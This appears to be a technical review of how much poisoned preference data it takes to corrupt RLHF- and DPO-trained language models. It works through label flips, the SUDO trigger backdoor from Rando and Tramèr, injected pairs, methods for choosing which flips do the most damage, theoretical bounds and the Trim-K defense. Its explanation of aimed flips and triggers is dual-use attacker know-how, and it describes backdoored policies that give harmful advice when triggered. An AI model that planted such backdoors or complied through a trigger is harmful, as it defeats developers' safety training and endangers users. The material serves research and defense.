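# How much poisoned preference data it takes to change a model trained with RLHF

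## Preference training, poisoned comparisons and how their effect is measured

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of their answers. Annotators read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and training then makes answers like the marked ones more likely. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) credits the method with the success of ChatGPT and describes it as one of several stages that now follow a model's initial training on web text. Developers often buy these judgments from outside annotators or download them from public datasets, and they cannot easily check each one. Someone who supplies part of the data can therefore try to steer the finished model, an attack known as data poisoning. In published experiments, the share of the data an attacker needs to supply ranges from about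 0.5% to 25% or more.

### The path of one comparison

A comparison, or preference pair, consists of a prompt, two answers and a label marking which answer is better. For example, a prompt might ask how to open a neighbor's locked door. One answer declines, the other gives instructions, and an annotator marks the refusal as better. Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the preferred answer (w for "win") and $y_l$ is the rejected one (l for "lose").

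The model has usually gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before it meets any comparisons. SFT is training on example answers, and it minimizes

$$-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\log \pi(y \mid x)\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, the language model that produces answers; $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability it gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$; and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the examples. Comparisons can already enter training at this step, because some developers fine-tune on the preferred answers. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, and Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, both fine-tuned on the preferred answers in their poisoned data.

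Next comes the reward model, a network that turns a prompt and an answer into a single score $r(x,y)$. Its training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that links scores to choices:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The left side is the probability that an annotator picks $y_w$ over $y_l$. If the two scores are equal it is 50%; if $y_w$ scores two points higher it is 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, which means minimizing

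$$-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\right].$$

The reward model's training depends only on the gap between the two scores. The door comparison trains it to score refusals of this kind above instructions, but gives it no information about how good either answer is in itself.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, then trains the policy against these scores. The policy writes a fresh answer to each prompt, the reward model scores it, and PPO changes the policy so as to maximize

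$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The notation $y\sim\pi$ means that the answers come from the policy itself, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, normally the one that SFT produced. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's answers, so it grows as the policy drifts from the starting model. The weight $\beta$ sets how heavily this drift is penalized, so a small $\beta$ leaves the policy freer to increase its reward, whether or not that reward is corrupted.

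Best-of-N selection is a simpler way to use the reward model. The policy writes $N$ answers $y_1,\dots,y_N$, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, $\arg\max_j r(x,y_j)$. Lambert uses the name only for selection when responding to a user, with no further training, and calls the method rejection sampling when the developer fine-tunes on the selected answers. Baumgärtner and colleagues use "best-of-N" for the training version. They sampled 32 answers per prompt, fine-tuned on the top-scoring ones and repeated the cycle three times.

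Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from the fact that the PPO objective has an exact solution,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big),$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$. The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the gap between two rewards for the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ term, which nobody can compute cheaply, cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

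$$-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Minimizing it raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with the starting model as the baseline for both.

Not all reinforcement learning on language models uses preference comparisons. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* that when a fixed rule checks the answers in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an attacker has no preference labels to corrupt.

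### Three kinds of poison

The least intrusive way to tamper with the door comparison is to flip its label. The attacker leaves the prompt and both answers unchanged but marks the instructions as preferred. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) chose label flips in *RLHFPoison* because annotators can typically only rank the answers they are given. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) also assumes that the attacker can't add anything to the dataset. The attacker may still be able to choose which comparisons to flip, and Wang's team assumed an attacker who can read the entire dataset before choosing.

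An attacker can also combine flipped labels with a trigger. Rando and Tramèr took comparisons from a public dataset released by the AI company Anthropic, appended the word "SUDO" to the prompts and swapped the labels, so that harmful answers are marked as preferred only when SUDO is present. The goal is to create a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when someone types the trigger. They assume the attacker is an annotator who writes both prompts and labels, while the developer's model generates the two answers.

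An attacker who injects pairs also writes the answers. Baumgärtner and colleagues wanted a policy that mentions a chosen entity, such as Coca Cola or Pfizer, in a chosen tone, without any trigger. They had another language model write answers for new comparisons. In some, an answer that mentions the entity in the chosen tone is preferred to one that the original annotators had rejected. In others, it is preferred to an answer that mentions the entity in the wrong tone. The rest rank the original rejected answer above the wrong-tone one, so that mentioning the entity in the wrong tone ranks below not mentioning it.

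The effect of this extra control depends on the training method. During PPO and best-of-N training, the policy writes its own training answers, so the attacker's text never appears among them. The poison reaches the policy through the reward model's scores, and also through the prompts if the developer reuses them. Rando and Tramèr call this reuse a crucial assumption of their attack. If the policy never writes the kind of answer the attacker wants, the corrupted reward model can't reinforce it. The attacker's text can still enter training at the SFT stage if the developer fine-tunes on the preferred answers. DPO trains directly on the text of the comparisons, so it raises the probability of the answer the attacker marked as preferred relative to the rejected one.

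### What counts as the dose

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 prompts with four comparisons each, and 8,000 of the 40,000 comparisons concern harmful requests. An attacker flips 400 of those 8,000, each on a different prompt. The developer trains for three epochs (passes over the data).

| Way of counting | Calculation | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned count | – | 400 |
| Share of all comparisons | 400 / 40,000 | 1% |
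| Share of prompts | 400 / 10,000 | 4% |
| Share of comparisons about harmful requests | 400 / 8,000 | 5% |
| Poisoned examples shown over three passes, relative to the size of the dataset | 1,200 / 40,000 | 3% |

The same attack can have different poisoning percentages depending on which data is counted. Baumgärtner and colleagues report a single attack as 1% of comparisons and 5.1% of fine-tuning examples, largely because their dataset has about nine comparisons per prompt. Sanderson's team counts its poisoned share of fine-tuning data over refusal examples only, 4,500 out of 24,500.

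The poisoned share of a dataset doesn't reflect the number of training passes. If 1% of the comparisons are poisoned, three passes leave the share at 1%, because the clean comparisons repeat as well, but the poison contributes three times as many updates as it would in one pass. Rando and Tramèr found that a second pass of PPO strengthens an attack, though by less than a larger share does in a single pass. The share is also ambiguous when poisoned pairs are injected, because they enlarge the dataset. Adding 400 pairs to 40,000 makes little difference, since they are 1% of the old total and 0.99% of the new one, but adding 10,000 makes the share 25% of the old total or 20% of the new one.

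### What counts as the response

Some measurements test only the reward model. Its accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons in which it gives the higher score to the answer that honest annotators preferred. To test for a backdoor, Rando and Tramèr computed this accuracy again with the trigger added to every prompt. Their reward model trained without poison reached about 73% with or without the trigger. Guessing would give 50%, and a figure below that means the trigger has made the reward model give the rejected answer the higher score in most comparisons.

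Researchers have to examine the policy's answers to tell whether it has changed, because a ranking can be reversed without changing the policy. One way is to score the answers with a reward model trained without poisoned data. Rando and Tramèr generated answers to 224 test prompts with and without the trigger, then deleted the trigger before scoring so that any difference came from the answers alone. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, used the gap between the two scores as a "poison score" and checked it against harmfulness ratings from GPT-4. Because such scores have no common unit, a two-point gap from one reward model may not be equivalent to a two-point gap from another trained on different comparisons.

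Attack success rate is easier to read. Sanderson and colleagues define it as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \Pr_{x\sim D_{\text{eval}}}\left[\pi(T(x)) \in B\right],$$

where $D_{\text{eval}}$ is a set of test prompts, $T(x)$ is the prompt with the trigger added, $\pi(T(x))$ is the policy's answer and $B$ is the set of unwanted behaviors. Somebody still has to decide which answers belong in $B$, and in this case the researchers read them by hand. Baumgärtner's team instead counted how often the top-ranked answer names the entity in the intended tone, and left the judgment of tone to a language model that agreed with human checkers on about 90% of a sample.

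Wang's team, whose attack aims at longer answers, reports the average answer length in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and the share of prompts on which the poisoned policy writes more than the clean one. If the attack had no effect on length, that share would be about 50%, apart from ties, because each policy would write the longer answer about half the time.

Whether a poisoning attack appears to succeed can depend on how its effect is measured. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes DPO runs in which 10% of the comparisons favored answers hostile to AI. The trained models came to favor the attacker's answer on nearly all of the poisoned training pairs, but they produced such answers far less often on new prompts. The paper suggests this may be because DPO optimizes the relative probability of two given answers and does not directly maximize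 the probability that the model will write the preferred one.

### Thresholds and curves

A dose-response curve plots the measured effect against the dose. A threshold is one point on that curve, the lowest tested dose at which the effect passes a chosen bar. Suppose the attack success rate is 4% at a poisoned share of 1%, 15% at 2%, 55% at 5% and 92% at 10%. The threshold is then a poisoned share of 2% if the bar is 10% success, 5% if the bar is 50%, and 10% if the bar is 90%. A second team that tested only shares of 5% and 10% would report a threshold of at least 5% with any of these bars, because it tested no lower share.

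The criteria used in published studies differ about as much. Baumgärtner and colleagues call an attack successful if the mentions the attacker wants increase over the rounds of training and reach at least 10% of answers after the third. Rando and Tramèr compared distributions of clean reward scores and saw the backdoor emerge in the policy at 5%. The next dose down was 4%, so their figure marks a dose below which the attack largely failed in that set-up. Wang and colleagues also give 5% in their conclusion, but as the dose that their main experiments used and showed to be sufficient, rather than as a threshold. They also tested 1%, 3%, 10% and 20%.

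Small test sets also make a weak effect at a low dose of poisoned data hard to distinguish from no effect. Pathmanathan's team used 200 prompts. A policy that misbehaves 5% of the time will do so on ten of them on average, but any count from four to sixteen would be unremarkable.

Findings on small amounts of poisoned data appear to contradict each other. Rando and Tramèr concluded that RLHF is surprisingly robust to them. Wang's team reports clearly longer answers at 5%, Baumgärtner's reports frequent entity mentions at 1% to 5%, and Pathmanathan and colleagues report harmful answers under DPO at 0.5%, though flipping preferences without a trigger took 25% or more. Later summaries can hide this disagreement. *GREAT* (2025), a paper on backdoors in RLHF, lists Rando and Tramèr's work among the evidence that as little as 1% to 5% of poisoned data can steer a model. Their 5% figure falls within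 that range, but they interpreted it as a sign of robustness.

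## How a small share of poisoned labels moves a learned preference

The Bradley-Terry formula determines how far a few wrong labels can move a learned score. Take a set of comparisons in which one answer has some feature, such as a polite tone, and the other lacks it. The answer with the feature wins a share $s$ of them. If the answers differ in no other systematic way, the reward model can do no better than give the feature a fixed score advantage $\Delta$, and its average loss is

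$$-s\log\sigma(\Delta)-(1-s)\log\sigma(-\Delta).$$

The loss is smallest where $\sigma(\Delta)=s$, which gives

$$\Delta=\ln\frac{s}{1-s}.$$

A feature that wins 75% of its comparisons therefore gets an advantage of $\ln 3$, or 1.10, and one that wins half gets none. The worked examples below apply this formula to invented numbers to show why a 5% share of wrong labels can barely matter in one case and reverse a preference in another.

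### Random flips

Suppose careless annotators reverse each label with probability $\varepsilon$, whatever the answers are. The feature then wins a share

$$s'=(1-\varepsilon)s+\varepsilon(1-s)=\tfrac12+(1-2\varepsilon)\left(s-\tfrac12\right).$$

With $s=0.75$, flipping 5% of labels gives $s'=0.725$ and reduces the score gap from 1.10 to 0.97. The gap falls to 0.62 at 20% flips and 0.20 at 40%. Random mistakes weaken every preference, but they reverse it only when more than 50% of labels are flipped.

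Experiments on language models show the same slow decline. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) used DPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 19,852 comparisons from the public UltraFeedback dataset. They flipped labels at random and repeated each run with three random seeds. A separate reward model compared the resulting models' answers with those of a DPO model trained on the original labels, so a win rate of 50% means no loss. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) reports how often DPO models beat the SFT model on Anthropic's dialogue comparisons (HH) and on a summarization dataset (TL;DR). In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) measured how often a DPO model ranks held-out HH comparisons correctly.

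| Measurement under random flips (%) | 0% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against DPO on clean labels (Luo and colleagues) | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 | – |
| Win rate against SFT, HH (*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*) | 85.4 | – | 80.4 | – | 69.8 |
| Win rate against SFT, TL;DR (same paper) | 72.2 | – | 64.6 | – | 56.1 |
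| Ranking accuracy, HH (Cho and colleagues) | 63.3 | 62.3 | 62.9 | 58.5 | 57.0 |

In the first row, flipping 10% of labels caused a drop of about four points. If the decline is roughly linear at the start, flipping 1% would cause a drop of less than half a point, which is smaller than the spread of about one point between seeds. Random errors at the rates poisoning studies use would therefore be hard to detect.

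The win rate falls faster as noise approaches 50%. According to *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024), ten extra points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points while noise stayed below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points once it exceeded 40%. Training still helped at 45% noise but did harm at 50%.

Some studies replace labels with random ones instead of flipping them. A random label is still right about half of the time, so the percentages in these studies are about twice the share of labels that are wrong. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports reward model accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench of 80% with 25% random labels, 76% with 50% and 72% with 75%. These shares correspond to flipping roughly 12.5%, 25% and 37.5% of labels. With only random labels, accuracy fell to 53%, close to guessing.

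The factor $1-2\varepsilon$ also appears in a standard correction for random noise. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives it as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w,y_l)-\varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y_l,y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon},$$

where $\mathcal{L}(y_w,y_l)$ is the DPO loss with the recorded label and $\mathcal{L}(y_l,y_w)$ the loss with the label reversed. The subtraction removes, on average, what the flipped labels contributed. At $\varepsilon=0.5$ the denominator is zero, because the labels then contain no information. The guide puts most real annotation noise between 5% and 20%. When Luo and colleagues gave this correction the true flip rate, it recovered only part of the loss: at 30% flips the win rate rose from 34.5% to 40.0%. Their own method, which reduces the weight of labels that the trained model contradicts, kept the win rate above 53%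 at every flip rate.

### Flips aimed at a near tie

An attacker who chooses which labels to flip can shift the preference more than the same number of random flips would. If the attacker flips only comparisons that the feature lost, each flip adds a win, so the feature's share of wins rises to $s'=s+\varepsilon$. Suppose annotators are nearly indifferent to a feature, which wins 47% of its comparisons and has a score gap of −0.12. Flipping 5% of the labels this way raises its share to 52% and the gap to +0.08, so the reward model now favors a feature that annotators slightly disliked. Flipping 5% at random would have raised the share only to 47.3%.

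In this example the attacker needs to poison just over 3% of the comparisons to reverse the preference. For a feature that wins only 25% of its comparisons, the attacker would need more than 25%. These are shares of only the comparisons where the two answers differ in the feature. If the answers differ in one comparison in ten, 5% of those comparisons is 0.5% of the whole dataset. Wang's team targeted answer length, which differs in nearly every comparison, so in that case the two shares are almost equal.

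A reward model weighs many features of an answer, and we can picture its weights as an arrow in a space with one dimension per feature. Luo and colleagues argue that random flips shorten this arrow without turning it, provided that the features have a symmetric distribution and the dataset is large. An attacker can turn the arrow with a minority of flips by picking a false direction and flipping only the comparisons on which it disagrees with the true one. Wherever the original labels matched the true direction, the new labels match the false one, and DPO moves toward it. If the feature differences are spread evenly in all directions, the share of comparisons to flip equals the angle between the two directions divided by 180 degrees, so a 9-degree turn would require flipping 5% of them.

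Their simulations, with 10% to 40% of labels flipped, show that random flips also cause error, because a finite dataset leaves some chance error in the learned direction. Compared with training on correct labels, DPO's average angular error was about two and a half times as large when the flips were random and almost four times as large when they depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference. Luo's correction method starts from an ordinary DPO fit, so if deliberately chosen flips have already turned that fit in the wrong direction, the method stays near that direction.

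Cho and colleagues measured a similar contrast in a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. Besides random flips, they tested flips that depended on answer length and made shorter answers look better. At a flip rate of 10%, random flips lowered ranking accuracy from 63.3% to 62.3%, while length-dependent flips lowered it to 51.7%, close to guessing. With length-dependent flips, accuracy stayed between 52% and 55% as the flip rate rose to 40%. The results varied by a point or two (20% of random flips did slightly less damage than 10%), but the difference between the two kinds of flips at 10% is far larger. The length-dependent flips are a clear exception to the conclusion of *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, which had found three types of noise about equally harmful and concluded that the rate matters rather than the type.

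Near ties also make flips hard to detect. Luo and colleagues show that if a label is equally likely to have been flipped or not, a defender who sees the label and knows the comparison's true score gap $\Delta$ will misjudge whether it was flipped with probability $1/(1+e^{|\Delta|})$, even using the best rule. The error rate is 25% for the preference with a gap of 1.10 and 47% for the one with a gap of −0.12, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

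### A trigger that only the attacker uses

Now suppose the attacker plants a backdoor like Rando and Tramèr's, with a trigger that no clean prompt contains. Refusals lose every triggered comparison, so $s=0$ and the formula gives a score gap of minus infinity. No finite gap minimizes the loss, so further training keeps widening the gap. The poisoned share of the whole dataset does not affect this result, because no clean label contradicts the poisoned ones.

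Clean comparisons that contain the trigger would again contradict the poisoned ones. Suppose the dataset contains 100 poisoned comparisons with the trigger and 20 clean ones, in which refusals win 15 times. Refusals then win 15 of 120, or 12.5%, and the gap is still −1.95. At the same clean win rate, the dataset would need 200 clean comparisons with the trigger to bring the gap to zero.

Such an attack is limited by how well the model learns from so few examples. The reward model, or the policy under DPO, first has to learn that the trigger changes which answer is preferred. Until it does, the poisoned comparisons look like mislabeled ordinary prompts, and the clean majority outweighs them. The number of examples this takes depends on the model and its training and can't be calculated from the formula. But the formula does help explain why Pathmanathan's team needed a far smaller poisoned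 share with a trigger than without one.

### From score gaps to a chosen policy

A small score gap can still mean a large change in behavior. The exact solution of the PPO objective implies, for two answers to the same prompt with a score gap of $\Delta$,

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\;e^{\Delta/\beta}.$$

With $\beta=0.1$, the shift from −0.12 to +0.08 in the near-tie example changes the last factor from 0.30 to 2.2. With $\beta=0.01$, the value in Luo's DPO experiments, a gap of +0.08 multiplies the odds by about 3,000. Actual training stops well before this optimum, so these factors show the direction of $\beta$'s effect but not its size.

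For the same reason, the reward that an attacker has to plant to obtain a chosen policy $\pi^\dagger$ is proportional to $\beta$. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, asked how many injected pairs this takes. Their attacker starts from a clean dataset $\overline{D}$ with $\overline{n}$ comparisons and looks for the smallest addition $D$ that brings the trained policy close enough to the target:

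$$\min_D |D|\quad\text{such that}\quad \left\|\pi^\dagger-L(\overline{D}\cup D,\pi_{\text{ref}})\right\|_1\le\epsilon.$$

$L$ is the training procedure, either RLHF or DPO. The norm is the sum of the differences in answer probabilities, averaged over prompts. The reward is linear, $r(x,y)=\omega^\top\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ is a fixed list of features and $\omega$ their weights.

For RLHF, the attacker's solution consists of identical copies of one comparison, whose feature difference points along the desired weights $\omega^\dagger$. A single copy is not enough because the Bradley-Terry loss limits its pull. A comparison stops pulling once the reward model agrees with its label by a wide margin. If the planted score gap is $g$, the pull is proportional to $g/(1+e^g)$, which never exceeds about 0.28. The attacker adds copies until their total pull balances that of the clean data. In the single-turn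 case with a KL penalty, the number required is at most

$$\hat n_{\text{RLHF}}\le\left\lceil\frac{\lambda\|\omega^\dagger\|^2+2\,\overline{n}\,\|\omega^\dagger\|}{0.28}\right\rceil,$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight of a penalty on large reward weights. The bound grows in proportion to the clean dataset, and it falls with $\beta$ because the attacker then needs smaller weights. A second version of the bound grows with the KL divergence between the target and the starting model. Without a KL penalty the target has to be a policy that always gives the same answer to a prompt, and the bound depends on the number of possible prompts and answers.

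These are loose upper bounds. If $\|\omega^\dagger\|=1$ and $\lambda$ is negligible, the formula gives an upper bound of about seven injected pairs for every clean comparison. This guarantees that an attack of that size works, but it does not show whether 1% would be enough.

For DPO, Nika and colleagues have an upper bound that also grows with the dataset, and a lower bound:

$$\hat n_{\text{DPO}}\ge 2\left\lceil\frac{\lambda}{2\cdot0.28}\left(\|\theta^\dagger-\theta_{\text{ref}}\|-\sqrt{\epsilon'}\right)^2\right\rceil-\overline{n}.$$

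Here $\theta^\dagger$ and $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ are the parameters of the target and the starting policy, $\epsilon'$ is a tolerance, and $\lambda$ is now the weight of an extra penalty on the distance between the trained and the starting parameters. The standard DPO loss has no such penalty, and with $\lambda=0$ the lower bound is no longer positive. Nika's team acknowledges that the same happens if the clean dataset is large. *Policy Teaching* also concludes that DPO gets harder to poison relative to RLHF the farther the target is from the starting policy, but this result depends on the same lower bound. The published backdoor experiments suggest the opposite, since DPO needed less poison than PPO, although the two teams did not use matched set-ups.

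### Choosing which labels to flip

Nika's team left label flips as an open problem, and *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* studies it for DPO. The paper describes Nika's result as showing that an attacker needs to inject a number of pairs proportional to the size of the dataset. But the result is only an upper bound on the number needed, so fewer pairs may be enough.

The analysis uses log-linear policies, in which the log-probability of an answer is a weighted sum of fixed features plus a constant for each prompt. Let $v_i$ be the features of the preferred answer in comparison $i$ minus those of the rejected one, and let $z_i$ be the DPO margin, the quantity inside the sigmoid. The comparison contributes $-\beta\sigma(-z_i)v_i$ to the gradient of the loss. If its label is flipped, it contributes $+\beta\sigma(z_i)v_i$ instead. Because $\sigma(z_i)+\sigma(-z_i)=1$, the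 flip changes the gradient by $\beta v_i$, whatever the current policy is.

The attacker can therefore work out the effect of every flip before training starts. Let $g^\dagger$ be the gradient of the clean loss at the target policy. The attacker needs a set of flips $F$ whose effects cancel it:

$$\beta\sum_{i\in F}v_i\approx-g^\dagger.$$

If the features have length at most one, a single flip contributes at most $2\beta$, so the attacker needs at least $(\|g^\dagger\|-\epsilon)/(2\beta)$ flips to get within a tolerance $\epsilon$. Because the loss is a sum over comparisons, doubling the dataset with the same mix of comparisons roughly doubles both $g^\dagger$ and the minimum number of flips. In this model, reaching a fixed target therefore requires flipping at least a roughly constant share of the dataset. The $\beta$ in the denominator doesn't mean that a small $\beta$ protects the policy,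 because the part of $g^\dagger$ that comes from the data contains the same factor.

Finding the smallest set of flips is computationally hard in general. The paper gives a lattice-based approximation, which is practical only for small datasets, and a faster greedy one. The greedy method repeatedly picks the flip best aligned with what remains to be canceled. It is guaranteed to work only when the flips have nearly unrelated effects. In a synthetic test, the guarantee covered only three flips, but the method still found most of the right labels to flip well beyond that number.

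The same geometry can also rule attacks out. No attack with $K$ flips can succeed if

$$(\|g^\dagger\|-\epsilon)^2>B^2\big(K+\mu K(K-1)\big),$$

where $B$ is the largest effect of a single flip and $\mu$ measures how closely the most similar pair of effects align, from 0 to 1. If all effects are at right angles, $K$ flips push at most $\sqrt{K}$ times as hard as one. If they all point the same way, they can push $K$ times as hard. A hundred unrelated flips are then worth ten aligned ones, which is the advantage of aimed flips over random ones in geometric form.

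The experiments with real data used two small subsets of Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset of ranked Reddit answers. One had 50 comparisons with 7 flipped labels, and the other had 401 with 10. The researchers chose the flips first, defined the target as the policy those flips would produce, and then tested whether the algorithms could recover them. Both algorithms did so on the 50-comparison subset, and the resulting policy was about 19 times as far from the clean policy as from the target. This shows that the search works when a solution exists, but it doesn't show how many flips a harmful target would need, because the target was derived from the flips.

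Several assumptions separate these theorems from language models. Both papers hold the features fixed and train only their weights, whereas fine-tuning a language model also changes its internal features. When the features change, the effect of a flip depends on the current parameters, as *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* also derives, so the attacker can't add up the effects in advance. Both attackers know the feature map, and Nika's can write a pair of answers with any feature difference it wants. The theorems also assume that training reaches the exact minimum of the loss. These assumptions mostly favor the attacker, but success is harder in the theorems because the attacker has to reproduce one complete target policy. Someone who only wants harmful answers to certain prompts would accept many policies, and might reach one with less poison.

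### What a defense can guarantee

In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, the same three researchers, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), later used the constant effect of a flip to build a defense. The size of this effect, $\beta\|v_i\|$, is the same whichever answer the label favors, so a developer can rank comparisons by how much damage a flip could do without knowing which ones the attacker flipped. Their method Trim-K deletes the $K$ highest-ranked comparisons, while Soft-Trim-K keeps them at reduced weight.

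For every attack with at most $K$ flips among $N$ comparisons, Trim-K keeps the gradient within

$$\frac{4\beta K}{N}+\frac{K\delta}{N-K}$$

of the gradient on clean data, where $\delta$ is the largest possible effect of a flip among the remaining comparisons. The first term is the cost of deleting honest data, and the second limits the damage from flips that survive. The bound rises smoothly with the poisoned share and has no threshold. To turn it into a bound on the policy, Yang and colleagues assume that training stays in a limited region around the starting parameters, and they divide by the curvature of the loss there, which can be small. The developer also has to choose $K$ in advance. If the attacker flips more labels than that, the guarantee no longer holds.

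The main experiments flipped 48,000 of 160,000 training comparisons, or 30%, which the paper calls a severe stress test. The policies were log-linear models on top of fixed sentence features. The researchers measured the KL divergence from the policy trained on clean labels, so lower is better. When the attacker flipped the comparisons with the largest effects, Trim-K reduced the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018. The gain was much smaller against the greedy targeted attack. A penalty on moving away from the starting parameters gave a divergence of 0.130 by itself and 0.118 with trimming.

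Across three datasets, the versions with this penalty beat ordinary DPO when the attacker flipped 20% to 30% of the labels. With fewer flips, deleting data and adding the penalty could do more harm than the attack. The published attacks on language models poisoned 0.5% to 5% of the data, far below the range in which the defense consistently helped.

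## Jailbreak backdoors under PPO: a corrupted reward model at 0.5%, a changed policy at 5%

The Bradley-Terry formula predicts that a few triggered comparisons can reverse a reward model's preference, because no clean label contradicts them. Rando and Tramèr tested this in 2023, in the first systematic measurement of poisoning through the whole RLHF process. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons made the reward model misrank most triggered pairs, but the backdoor appeared in the policy only when they poisoned 5%.

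### How the experiment worked

Rando and Tramèr trained the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions (7B and 13B) of LLaMA-2, Meta's open-weight model family. The comparisons came from Anthropic's public dataset, where annotators judged which answer was more helpful in one part and which was less harmful in the other. SFT used the preferred answers from both parts. The main reward models and PPO runs used only the harmlessness part, about 42,500 comparisons. All poisoned shares below are percentages of that part.

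For each poisoning rate, the authors added the SUDO trigger to randomly chosen comparisons and flipped their labels. They did this before SFT, so the fine-tuning data was also poisoned. Each reward model was an SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a score. PPO then made one pass over the same prompts, including the triggered ones. To save compute, the authors used 7B reward models for the 13B policies too.

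PPO was hard to keep stable. Some policies began giving empty answers or very long, repetitive ones. The authors tuned the KL penalty and the length of training, and they added degenerate answers like these to the reward model's training data as rejected examples.

They tested the reward models on about 2,200 held-out comparisons. To test the policies, they used a clean 7B reward model to score each policy's most likely answer to each of the 224 test prompts.

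### Two curves from the same poison

The table shows the reward models' accuracy on triggered comparisons alongside the result for the policies. The paper gives the lowest and highest counts, and the others can be calculated from the dataset size.

| Poisoned share | Poisoned count | 7B reward model, accuracy with trigger | 13B reward model, accuracy with trigger | 7B and 13B policies with trigger |
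|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 73.3% | 76.3% | harmless |
| 0.5% | 212 | 42.5% | 45.1% | – |
| 1% | 425 | 42.3% | 42.0% | no backdoor |
| 3% | 1,276 | 38.2% | 29.5% | no backdoor (7B) |
| 4% | 1,701 | 30.4% | 31.4% | no backdoor |
| 5% | 2,127 | 28.2% | 28.7% | backdoor |
| 10% | 4,253 | 27.2% | 28.4% | stronger backdoor |

On comparisons without the trigger, accuracy stayed between 73% and 75% for the 7B reward models and between 75% and 77% for the 13B ones, so a developer who tested only on these would not have noticed the poisoning.

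Accuracy with the trigger has a natural floor of about 27%. An unpoisoned 7B reward model misranks about 27% of the pairs, so if the trigger reversed every score gap, the model would rank only those pairs correctly. The poisoned 7B reward model had almost reached this floor at a share of 5%, which explains why the attack gained little from larger shares. With 212 poisoned comparisons, its accuracy had already fallen two-thirds of the way to the floor. The curve can't be used to find a threshold for the reward model, because the attack worked at the lowest dose tested.

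With 2,200 test comparisons, each figure in the table has a standard error of about one percentage point, so small differences mean little. The two reward models differ by nearly nine points at 3%, which is too large a gap to be sampling error in the test set. It could come from the difference in model size or from chance variation in a single training run. Rando and Tramèr saw no clear sign that larger reward models are harder to poison. They also trained 7B reward models with six other triggers, from a single character to a long made-up word, and found similar curves.

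For the policies, the paper reports distributions of clean reward scores but no attack success rate. At 5%, answers with the trigger score visibly lower than answers without it in both model sizes, and the gap is wider at 10%. The paper also prints the policies' answers to eight randomly chosen prompts, which show an abrupt change between 4% and 5%. With the trigger present, both policies trained at 4% refused or dodged all eight requests. At 5%, the 13B policy complied with all eight and the 7B policy with most of them. Asked how to steal from the clothing store where the user works, the 13B policy trained at 4% replied "Sorry, what?", while the one trained at 5% suggested wearing the clothes out of the store. Eight prompts are too few to rule out a weak effect at 4%, because a policy that complied 20% of the time would still refuse or dodge all eight about one time in six.

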